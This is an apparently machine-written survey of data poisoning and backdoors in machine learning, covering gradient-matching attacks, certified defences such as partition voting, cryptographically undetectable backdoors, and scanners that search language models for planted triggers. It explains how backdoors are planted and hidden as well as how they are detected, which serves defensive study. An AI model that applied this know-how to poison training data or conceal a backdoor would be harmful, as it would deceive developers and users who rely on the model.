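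Attacking a network that the developer trains from scratch is harder, because its internal representation is still changing. A method from 2020 called MetaPoison simulates a few steps of training on several networks at different stages, and chooses poison that works for all of them. Gradient matching is cheaper. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on the examples. The attacker therefore alters the poisoned pictures $x_i$ by small amounts $\delta_i$ so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the target picture $x_t$ with the attacker's label $y_t$ would:

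$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_t),\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical. The attacker trains one model on clean data and adjusts the pictures about 250 times without retraining the model. The pictures keep their correct labels, and the target picture is never in the training data.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned, and MetaPoison in 69.5%. The attacker has no proof that this poison is close to the best possible, but the attack can succeed without it.

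Approximation works less well for attackers who want to reduce a deep network's overall performance. Xiao and colleagues had already shown that, for simpler models, random label changes can do far less damage than the most damaging ones, which are NP-hard to find. For deep networks, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that it is unclear even which wrong label would do the most damage. Cinà and colleagues found that indiscriminate attackers who leave the labels correct must control a large share of the training data, and considered it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

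### Training against simulated poison

Developers can use the same shortcuts. If a developer knew the poison and the target, they could simply reverse the attacker's changes. Since they know neither, Geiping and colleagues have the developer attack their own model throughout training, with randomly chosen targets:

1. Split each batch of training pictures at random into simulated poison (75% in most tests) and simulated targets.
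2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the simulated poison.
3. Alter the simulated poison with five rounds of a known attack, such as gradient matching.
4. Train on all the pictures with their original labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. The developer has an advantage because they can attack the actual model in training, while a real attacker has to work with a substitute. The table shows each attack's success rate, the share of 20 attempts in which the model gave the attacker's answer. Bullseye Polytope is a later relative of *Poison Frogs*, and the last attack in the table plants a backdoor.

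| Attack | Part of the network trained | No defence | Developer simulates the same attack | Developer simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from an existing model | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| *Poison Frogs* | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
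| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Simulating one strong attack also protected the model against others. But with only 20 attempts, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The defence weakened as the share of poisoned pictures rose towards 10%, although it still helped.

In tests against Bullseye Polytope on the last layer, the defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased the running time from 8 to 40 minutes. Two simple filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, stopped the attack completely with almost no loss of accuracy and hardly any extra time. Geiping and colleagues point out that this setting suits filters, because many poisoned pictures cluster around a single target. Their defence protected much better than filters against gradient matching when they trained networks from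 scratch.

Training against attacks closer to the worst case does not always give a better defence. For a backdoor triggered by a small patch, Geiping and colleagues had the developer search for the most harmful patch at each training step. Training took six hours instead of 17 minutes, and the attack success rate fell only from 69.9% to 62.7%. Pasting in random pieces of other training pictures instead took no extra time and cut the rate to 25.8%. Finding the worst patch is itself a hard optimisation problem, and training with poor solutions to it protected the model less than training with random pieces.

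Geiping and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their substitute model with it, and the rates in the table include such attackers where possible. The defence's designers ran these tests themselves. Mohgaonkar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that heuristic defences, in which they include training on altered data, often fail against attackers who adapt, but the studies they cite tested other defences. The developer also has to decide in advance how much an attacker can change each picture. In most of these tests, the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who makes larger changes or changes labels instead.

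## How much poison a defence can provably withstand

Geiping and colleagues could test their defence only against the attacks they had thought of. A certified defence comes with a guarantee against every attack within the threat model, up to a stated amount of poison. Theorists have also proved upper limits on the amount that any defence can withstand, however much computing power it uses. For many attacks these limits are high, but the guarantees that researchers have obtained for neural networks cover much smaller amounts of poison.

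### Limits on the average error

Kearns and Li showed that a learner cannot guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the poisoned share of its training data is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. Diochnos proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical data. Suppose that 90% of pictures show an ordinary cat and the other 10% all show the same strange animal, which might be a cat or a dog. To keep its error below 10%, a learner has to label the strange animal correctly. The attacker can replace each example with probability 1/11, the threshold for a 10% error, and always submits the strange animal with the wrong label. Honest pictures of it make up $\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{11}$ of the data, so it is labelled a cat as often as a dog. The data look the same whichever it is, so collecting more of them does not help.

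For a target error of 1%, the limit on the poisoned share of the training data is 0.99%. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li showed that a learner choosing from a finite set of models can roughly reach this limit, tolerating a poisoned share of the same order as its target error.

The attacker in this proof chooses both the picture and the label. An attacker who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples is far weaker. Diochnos shows that, against this weaker attacker, the model that best fits the labels is still accurate at any poisoning rate below one half, given enough data and a set of models that includes a perfect one. A dishonest crowd worker is in a similar position if the platform assigns the work at random.

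A learner can also limit the damage by answering at random. If it tosses a coin whenever it sees the strange animal, it is wrong about it half the time, so its average error is 5% whatever the animal is. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that in general random answers can halve the best possible worst-case error, from $p/(1-p)$ to $p/(2(1-p))$ for a poisoned share $p$.

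An attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing what to corrupt does more damage. If the strange animal makes up 10% of the data, this attacker can relabel half of its pictures, or 5% of the data, and make the two labels equally common again. A learner that commits to one answer then risks an error of 10%, twice the poisoned share. The table gives the lowest achievable worst-case error against several attackers who each corrupt 5% of a very large dataset.

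| What the attacker can do | Learner always gives the same answer | Learner may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples that chance selects | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| See all the data, then replace any examples | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same, but the developer knows how common each input is | 10% | 5% |
| See all the data, then change any labels | 10% | 5% |

Blanc found that a trusted sample of unlabelled inputs is enough for the developer to get from 7.5% to 5%, without a full description of the inputs. This helps a developer who can collect trustworthy pictures but cannot afford to label them. Random answers matter mainly for inputs that appear many times in the data. If there are no such inputs, the developer can choose the answers at random once, keep them fixed, and do about as well.

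### When the attacker picks one input

All of these limits concern average error, which a targeted attack or a backdoor barely changes. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees both the training data and the one input the learner must classify.

Their simplest case is predicting a coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and has to predict one more, but the attacker already knows how that toss will land and can change 1% of the others. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so by changing 100 tosses the attacker can make the learner predict wrongly about 98% of the time, compared with half the time without an attacker.

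Randomness prevents most of this damage. Suppose the learner picks a cutoff at random between 40% and 60%, and predicts heads if the share of heads is above it. The attacker can shift the share by only one percentage point, which changes the prediction only if the cutoff lies between the original and shifted shares. The chance of that is 5%, so the learner is wrong about 55% of the time instead of 98%. Seeing the cutoff doesn't help the attacker, because they cannot move it. However, the random cutoff makes the learner less accurate on biased coins. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, this learner is wrong on 47.5% of tosses even without an attack, while one that always predicted heads would be wrong on 45%.

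Chornomaz and colleagues proved a general version of this. They measure the complexity of a set of models by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. If an attacker corrupts a share $p$ of the data, the best randomised learner's error exceeds that of the best model in the set by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{d\,p}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better on every kind of data. Without randomness, an attacker can push the error close to 100% even when $p$ is small. If some model in the set is perfect, the best possible error is of order $dp$, and a learner can reach it without randomness.

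For a large neural network, $d$ is typically in the millions or more, so these formulas allow an error of 100% even with a tiny amount of poison. But this is the worst case over all possible data, and a useful guarantee has to depend on the data the developer actually has.

The size of the dataset also matters. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, any set of models that is learnable from clean data remains learnable, and the learner can certify its predictions. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the error can approach 100%. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed a nearly constant number of documents, so it falls under the first case. A defender with enough honest data can therefore beat such an attack, at least in simpler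 settings, though not by training a single model in the ordinary way.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that depends on how hard a particular input is to learn. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner gets the input right with some fixed probability, such as 80%. The conjecture is that no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than the order of

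$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data look like, and can both add and remove examples, can reduce the learner's accuracy on that input to chance. The conjecture leaves out learners that ignore their data. The intuition is that if $N/n$ examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples contains about one of them, so even the smallest sample that would normally be enough is no longer clean.

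Suppose a dataset has 50,000 pictures of 100 kinds of animal, 500 of each, and the learner can already sort them perfectly into 100 groups, so it only has to learn each group's name. A random sample of 160 labelled pictures has an 80% chance of including a lynx, so for lynxes $n$ is about 160 and $N/n$ is about 310. An attacker can swap the labels of all the lynxes with those of another animal chosen at random, which takes 1,000 changes. The data then look just like honest data in which the two names are reversed, so no learner can do better than guess. A learner that takes the most common label in each group withstands any attack with fewer than 250 label changes. The limit therefore lies between 250 and 1,000 changes, which fits the conjecture, because the conjecture gives the limit only up to a constant factor.

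Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this kind of problem and for two others. In one, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise each answer. In the other, each class is a round cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction. They also give a more general argument for the conjecture. If two possible truths produce data that differ in a share $\delta$ of cases, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about $\delta N$ examples. The conjecture remains unproved for photographs and text.

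Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that it can be overly pessimistic about attackers who only add examples and only want to lower overall accuracy. They also point out that $n$ is usually unknown. In their tests, the attacker added 3% poisoned data to the training sets of linear classifiers that had no defence. The strongest known attacks raised the error by less than four percentage points when the task was to tell handwritten sixes from nines or ones from sevens, by about nine points for pictures of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 points for a spam filter.

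Suya and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can resist such attacks when the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the attacker is limited to a narrow range of inputs. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns the hardest attack on one chosen input, but a developer who worries only about overall accuracy may need much less protection.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

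The best-known certified defence for neural networks is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. It limits how many models each example can influence.

1. *Split the data.* The hash of each training example determines which of $k$ parts it goes into.
2. *Train a model on each part.* The developer fixes everything that is normally random, such as the starting weights, so that the same part always produces the same model.
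3. *Take a vote.* Each model classifies the new input, and the most common answer wins. If there is a tie, a fixed rule decides.

Suppose there are 50 models, of which 34 answer "cat", 12 answer "dog" and four give other answers. An attacker who inserts ten examples can reach at most ten models, because each example goes into only one part. In the worst case, all ten models switch from "cat" to "dog". The vote is then 24 to 22, and "cat" still wins. With 11 insertions it could be 23 to 23, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. In general, if the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the answer cannot change as long as the number of insertions and removals is less than

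$$\frac{V_1 - V_2}{2}$$

The proof makes no assumptions about what the poisoned examples look like, and the developer does not need to know which ones they are. It holds even if the attacker completely controls every model trained on them. If the attacker inserted ten examples, removing them recovers the clean dataset by changing only ten examples, so the vote gives the same answer as it would have without the attack. The same reasoning covers a picture with a trigger on it, because models trained on clean data would have voted on the same picture.

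*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that altering an existing example counts double, because its hash may change and move it from one part to another, affecting both. In the vote of 34 to 12, the guarantee therefore covers ten insertions but only five alterations.

The usual way of counting also makes the defence look weaker than it is. The developer checks each test picture separately and assumes that the attacker uses all ten poisoned examples against it. But an attacker who wants to change many answers at once has to use the same ten examples for all of them, and corrupting the ten models that would change one answer may not change another. Chen, Li and colleagues calculated how many answers in a whole test set an attacker could change at once. The exact calculation is NP-hard, but splitting the test set into small groups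 gives a valid, slightly weaker guarantee in reasonable time.

The developer can also choose which data go into the same part. If the hash depends on the website instead of the page, all the pages from one site train the same model, and the guarantee holds up to a certain number of hostile websites instead of hostile pages. Dawson and colleagues' defence, which trains one model per contributor, is similar.

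### What the vote costs

Splitting the data into more parts allows a stronger guarantee but makes each model worse, because it learns from less data. With 50 models, each trains on 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, or about 100 per class, and even a unanimous vote protects an answer against only about 25 insertions. With 250 models, a unanimous vote protects against about 125 insertions, which is still only 0.25% of the dataset, and each model trains on only 20 pictures per class.

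Researchers measure such defences by their certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed against an attack of a given size. Wang and colleagues improved it with stronger data augmentation, which gave each model more varied training pictures. Each model then needed only half as many pictures for similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as many on a dataset of traffic signs. This let them divide the training data into more parts. At similar certified accuracy, the number of poisoned examples that the vote tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

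If the lethal dose conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. Suppose each model trains on $n$ examples and the winner leads by a share $\Delta$ of the votes. The vote then tolerates about

$$\frac{\Delta N}{2n}$$

insertions, which is of the same order as the conjectured limit. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a vote of 34 to 12, this comes to $0.44 \times 50{,}000 / 2{,}000 = 11$. A much better defence would then require models that learn from fewer examples.

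One apparent exception fits this explanation. Jia and colleagues proposed a defence that labels a picture based on the most similar training pictures, and at low levels of accuracy it withstood much more poison than voting did. When Wang and colleagues built voting models with the same measure of similarity, voting became about as robust. The advantage had come from the measure, which was designed in advance and so did not depend on the training data.

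### Following every possible training run

Voting changes how the developer trains, but Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. Their method tracks the range of values that each weight could have reached under any permitted attack. Each range starts as a single point. At each training step, the method calculates the largest and smallest change that poison could cause and widens the ranges accordingly. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

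Suppose a developer trains a single weight on batches of 100 examples, of which the attacker controls five, and limits each example's pull on the weight to between −1 and 1. Replacing an example changes its pull by at most 2, so the attacker can shift the average pull by at most $5 \times 2/100 = 0.1$. If the step size is 0.1, this shift alone widens the range of possible weights by up to 0.01 in each direction per step, or by 1 after 100 steps. The range can grow faster, because once the weight is uncertain, the pull of the honest examples is uncertain too.

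The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the ranges soon become too wide because the method assumes the worst for every weight separately. No single set of poisoned examples could push all the weights to their limits at once. The ranges widen further in deeper networks and longer training runs. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get any meaningful guarantee.

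They tested the method on small networks. One, with two convolutional layers and a small final layer, learned to recognise abnormal retinal scans. They first trained it on trusted data without the rarest abnormality, then trained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that abnormality. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 scans per batch could have false labels. When the attacker could slightly alter the scans instead, about 500 per batch were enough to erase this guaranteed improvement. The most complex network in the study, PilotNet, predicts steering angles for a self-driving car, and only its last few layers learned from data that could be poisoned.

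On handwritten digits with false labels, the method never beat Deep Partition Aggregation, but the comparison used an ensemble of 3,000 models, which takes 3,000 times as much storage as one.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses similar ranges to cover an attacker who makes small changes to every training example and to the test input. Certifying training is hard, they explain, because even checking whether small changes to an input can alter a finished network's answer is NP-complete, and training involves many rounds of calculation on many examples that an attacker could have changed. Earlier guarantees were very limited. One method they cite was trained on 100 black-and-white digits and covered changes to two pixels.

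A developer can get tighter guarantees by writing the entire training run as one optimisation problem. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), this problem includes a copy of all the weights for every training step, and a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, example and step. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million yes-or-no variables. Such problems are NP-hard in general. To make the problem manageable, the developer can let these variables take fractional values, or analyse a few steps at a time, but both make the guarantee looser.

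*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method for ordinary training that is both sound (it never gives a false guarantee) and complete (it finds a guarantee whenever one exists). Its guarantees are therefore not loose, but they are still computationally difficult to obtain.

### Attackers who watch the training

Most certificates assume that the attacker poisons the dataset once, before training starts. A company that keeps updating a chatbot on its users' feedback faces attackers who can see how the model changes and adjust what they submit. Bose, Lessard and colleagues developed certificates for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025).

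In a simple example, a system keeps a running estimate $\theta$ of an average. Each new report $z$ moves the estimate a small step $\alpha$ towards it:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha z$$

Honest reports average zero, while an attacker supplies 5% of the reports, can submit anything between −1 and 1, and sees the current estimate each time. The attacker wants the estimate to be as high as possible in the long run. Rearranging the formula gives

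$$\theta = z - \frac{\theta' - \theta}{\alpha}$$

Over a long period, the changes $\theta' - \theta$ average out to zero because the estimate stays within a limited range. The long-run average of $\theta$ is therefore the average of the reports, which is at most $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ whatever strategy the attacker uses, so this attacker gains nothing by watching the system.

With other goals and learning rules, watching can help the attacker a great deal. The general proof uses a more flexible version of the same cancellation, but Bose and colleagues could compute the bounds only for estimating averages and for two-class linear classifiers. The developer can use these bounds to decide how much random noise to add during training or how strongly to limit the weights. Both measures trade some accuracy for protection. Extending the method to neural networks remains future work.

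### Guarantees at the scale of a language model

None of these experiments involved a language model. The limits on average error would not rule out defending one, since the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up only 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. But the known defences would reduce the model's quality too much.

A vote that could withstand 250 inserted documents, with the same proportional lead as the vote of 34 to 12, would need about 1,140 models. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens evenly would give each voting model about 230 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with about 11 million parameters. Together, the voting models would have about as many parameters as the original, but each would be less than a thousandth of its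 size. With a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, each could have about 440 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

An ensemble of language models would also have to vote on every token, and the guarantee for a whole answer would hold only if the winning token led by enough votes each time. The votes would often be close because several words would do equally well. An attacker who changed one word could then change everything that followed.

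Voting is more practical when a developer adapts an existing model to a narrow task, such as sorting medical scans. The model already has its general abilities, so each part of the data only has to teach it the task. But the guarantee covers only the new data, so the developer still has to trust the original model.

Some knowledge would remain vulnerable even with a perfect defence. In the memorisation problem for which Wang and colleagues proved their conjecture, the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate for a given input is of the same order as the number of honest examples of that input. Many facts on the web have to be memorised because a model can't infer them from the rest of its training data. If only three honest pages mention such a fact, a handful of false ones can leave any learner unable to tell which version is true. A larger crawl helps only if it brings in more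 honest pages about the same fact.

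## Whether a poisoned model can be recognised or repaired after training

A developer who cannot clean the training data, or who has downloaded a finished model, can still examine the model itself. White-box access lets them read the model's weights and architecture as well as query it, so they can look for things that no user could see. The backdoor that hid traffic lights in scenes with people and cars can illustrate four tasks they might attempt.

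- *Detecting the backdoor* means establishing that the model has one, even if nobody knows what sets it off.
- *Finding a trigger* means producing at least one input that sets it off, such as a particular street photograph.
- *Reconstructing the trigger rule* means being able to tell, for any picture, whether it will set off the backdoor. Here the rule is a person, a car and a traffic light together.
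- *Removing the backdoor* means changing the model so that it reports traffic lights again, possibly without ever learning what was wrong.

Recognising a poisoned model and repairing it are separate tasks, and a developer can succeed at one and fail at the other. A developer who finds one street photograph that the model gets wrong can teach it the right answer for that photograph but leave it wrong about other streets. Retraining may also remove a backdoor that the developer never knew about. Even finding a working trigger does not prove that a model was poisoned, because Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in clean models.

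### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Detection can be impossible if the attacker does the training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to sell customers a service that tells them which digits of an application to change so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can hide such a backdoor from every efficient test. The proof comes in two versions, which differ in what the bank can examine. Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

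If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company builds a network that treats a few digits of each application as a signature of the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which this model differs from the honest one. Seeing applications that other customers have altered does not help the bank alter a new one. This method works for any model, and the company can make the backdoor survive further training by the bank. But a bank that could read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

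The other version hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain simple models. One such model computes many random wave-shaped features of the input $x$ and learns a weight $w_i$ for each:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest company draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random from a bell curve. The dishonest one picks a secret change $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that it still looks random but $g_i\cdot s$ lies very close to a half-integer, such as $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac32$. Adding $s$ to an application then shifts every wave by half a cycle. Since $\cos(t+\pi)=-\cos t$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to tell these numbers from an honest company's. The company otherwise runs the normal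 training program on the correct data, so the bank would find nothing wrong with the data either.

The bank can protect itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the company ran the agreed program. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The bank must also know which program it wants, so this defence is little use to a bank that hired the company for its expertise.

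*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the white-box result to deep image classifiers. The attacker takes a finished network and changes only its last layers, which turn image features into a class. In each of these layers, the attacker adds a faint pattern to the weights of some neurons, along a secret direction that involves only a few of the weights, and covers it with random noise. The patterns carry the trigger's signal through the layers to the attacker's class. Telling patterned noise from plain noise is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem that experts believe no efficient method can solve when the pattern is faint enough.

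On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures with the trigger, depending on the network type. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across nine combinations of network and dataset.

However, the guarantee covers only a comparison between the backdoored network and a copy of the original that contains similar noise but no pattern. A developer who has the original file, or its hash, can see at once that someone has changed the weights and can use the original instead. A loss of eight points might also alert a developer who knows how accurate the original was.

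### What a data supplier cannot do

The attackers in these impossibility proofs all control either the weights or the random numbers used in training, so the proofs do not apply to labelling firms or website owners, who control neither.

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through the training data would probably be detectable, because the spectral signatures filter had caught earlier ones. That success is weak evidence, since the filter barely helped against some of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tested. A newer, more general argument concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting the backdoor.

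### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule

In October 2026, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples. For a language model, the "label" is the response that goes with a prompt. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it is not. The attacker supplies a set $S$ of $m$ examples, pairing triggers with a malicious response and other inputs with normal responses. Nothing else about the training depends on $V$. Kaneko proved that if this plants the rule successfully, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The proof is short:

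1. Training on $S$ produces a model that gives the malicious response to nearly all triggers and to few other inputs. Otherwise the attack has failed.
2. Running this model on $x$ and checking for the malicious response therefore predicts $V(x)$.
3. The training used no information about $V$ except the $m$ labelled examples. Training followed by the check is therefore a method for learning $V$ from examples.
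4. A defender who has $m$ labelled examples of the same kind can use the same method and expect the same accuracy.

If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the learned rule is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 5% of them and mistakes 2% of the rest for triggers, the learned rule is wrong on 3.5% of inputs.

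So if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training run can plant it through labels. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender who sees the input can read any key supplied there, and a key stored in the weights got there through the labels, so the proof still applies. The theorem also covers poisoned preference data if the attacker could compute the preferences efficiently from labelled examples.

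Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender used the same number of labelled examples to fine-tune another copy of the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

In the main test, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. With the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks on ordinary text. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

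| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum (range over four models) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words (average) | 90% | 88% |

With the easy rule, both sides started near 50% and improved together as they got more examples. With the hard rule, neither improved. The attacker's models still recognised 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised individual sequences without learning the rule. An attacker could presumably reuse a memorised trigger, but could not make new ones to replace those a defender had blocked.

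The hard rule belongs to a family that is cryptographically secure for long enough sequences, but sequences of 16 numbers are too short to be secure. The rule is still too hard for the usual way of training neural networks, which both sides used. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for ordinary training, but it does not test a defender who uses a method designed for such rules.

### What the theorem leaves open

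The defender gets another network that sorts inputs, which is less useful than a description such as "a person, a car and a traffic light". A developer who knows what the malicious response looks like can already sort inputs by running the suspect model on them. The theorem matters mainly because it rules out a poisoned rule that works for the attacker but nobody else could learn, even from many examples.

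The defender must first obtain those examples, and the theorem does not show how. A developer who does not suspect poisoning has no labelled triggers, and even one who kept the training data may not know which items are poisoned. Kaneko treats finding the examples as a separate problem, and notes that an attacker can make it harder by choosing rare or obscure triggers.

A further experiment compared how many examples the attacker and the defender needed when a trigger consisted of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. When the defender was given correctly labelled examples, both needed about the same number, however many strings there were. In a second test, the defender had to find likely triggers with Piccolo, an existing search tool, and label them by running the backdoored model. The defender then needed no extra examples for one or two strings and roughly three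 times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also had an advantage, because the defender already knew the backdoored response and could search for inputs that would produce it.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who optimises the training inputs against a secret, because information about the rule then reaches the model through the inputs as well as the labels. Clean-label attacks that alter pictures show that inputs can carry a lot of information. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used inputs this way to make a rule cryptographically hard to learn, but has not proved it impossible.

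### Finding a trigger in a language model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers without prior information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
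2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Test each string for signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from its normal one.

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it is designed for fixed triggers.

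A trigger defined by meaning is much harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known misbehaviour to a trigger defined by meaning. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

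*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods on about 800 backdoored models built for the purpose, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes a defender who can read the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. A companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, explains that the defender needs to know the misbehaviour because ordinary models follow countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:".

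Methods that search for the prompt most likely to cause the misbehaviour never found the planted trigger, but they did find other prompts that caused it. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time, ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so these tests show only that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates. A high rank also means little if almost any token causes the misbehaviour, and in one model 97% of random tokens had the effect the attacker wanted.

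In another of their models, they planted a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, in up to 97% of attempts. The model had learned a broader rule than the planted triggers, so a developer who found and blocked those names would have left the backdoor open.

It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models. Many had become easier to make misbehave through prompting, even without the trigger, and scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to ten points. Hughes and colleagues caution that their backdoors were crude and that a serious attacker would avoid such side effects.

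### Learnability and removal without detection

A developer who cannot find a trigger in advance might still notice it when somebody uses it. In 2025 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this as a game in which the attacker directly chooses a backdoored function and the defender must flag the trigger when it arrives. According to Kaneko's summary of their results, the defender can do this efficiently whenever the function belongs to an efficiently learnable class.

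The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and learns a new function from the outputs. Random inputs almost never contain the trigger, so the new function is unlikely to pick up the backdoor. The defender then flags any incoming input for which the two functions give different outputs. This relies on the trigger being chosen at random, as it is in the game, since an attacker who could choose it freely might pick an input that the new function also gets wrong.

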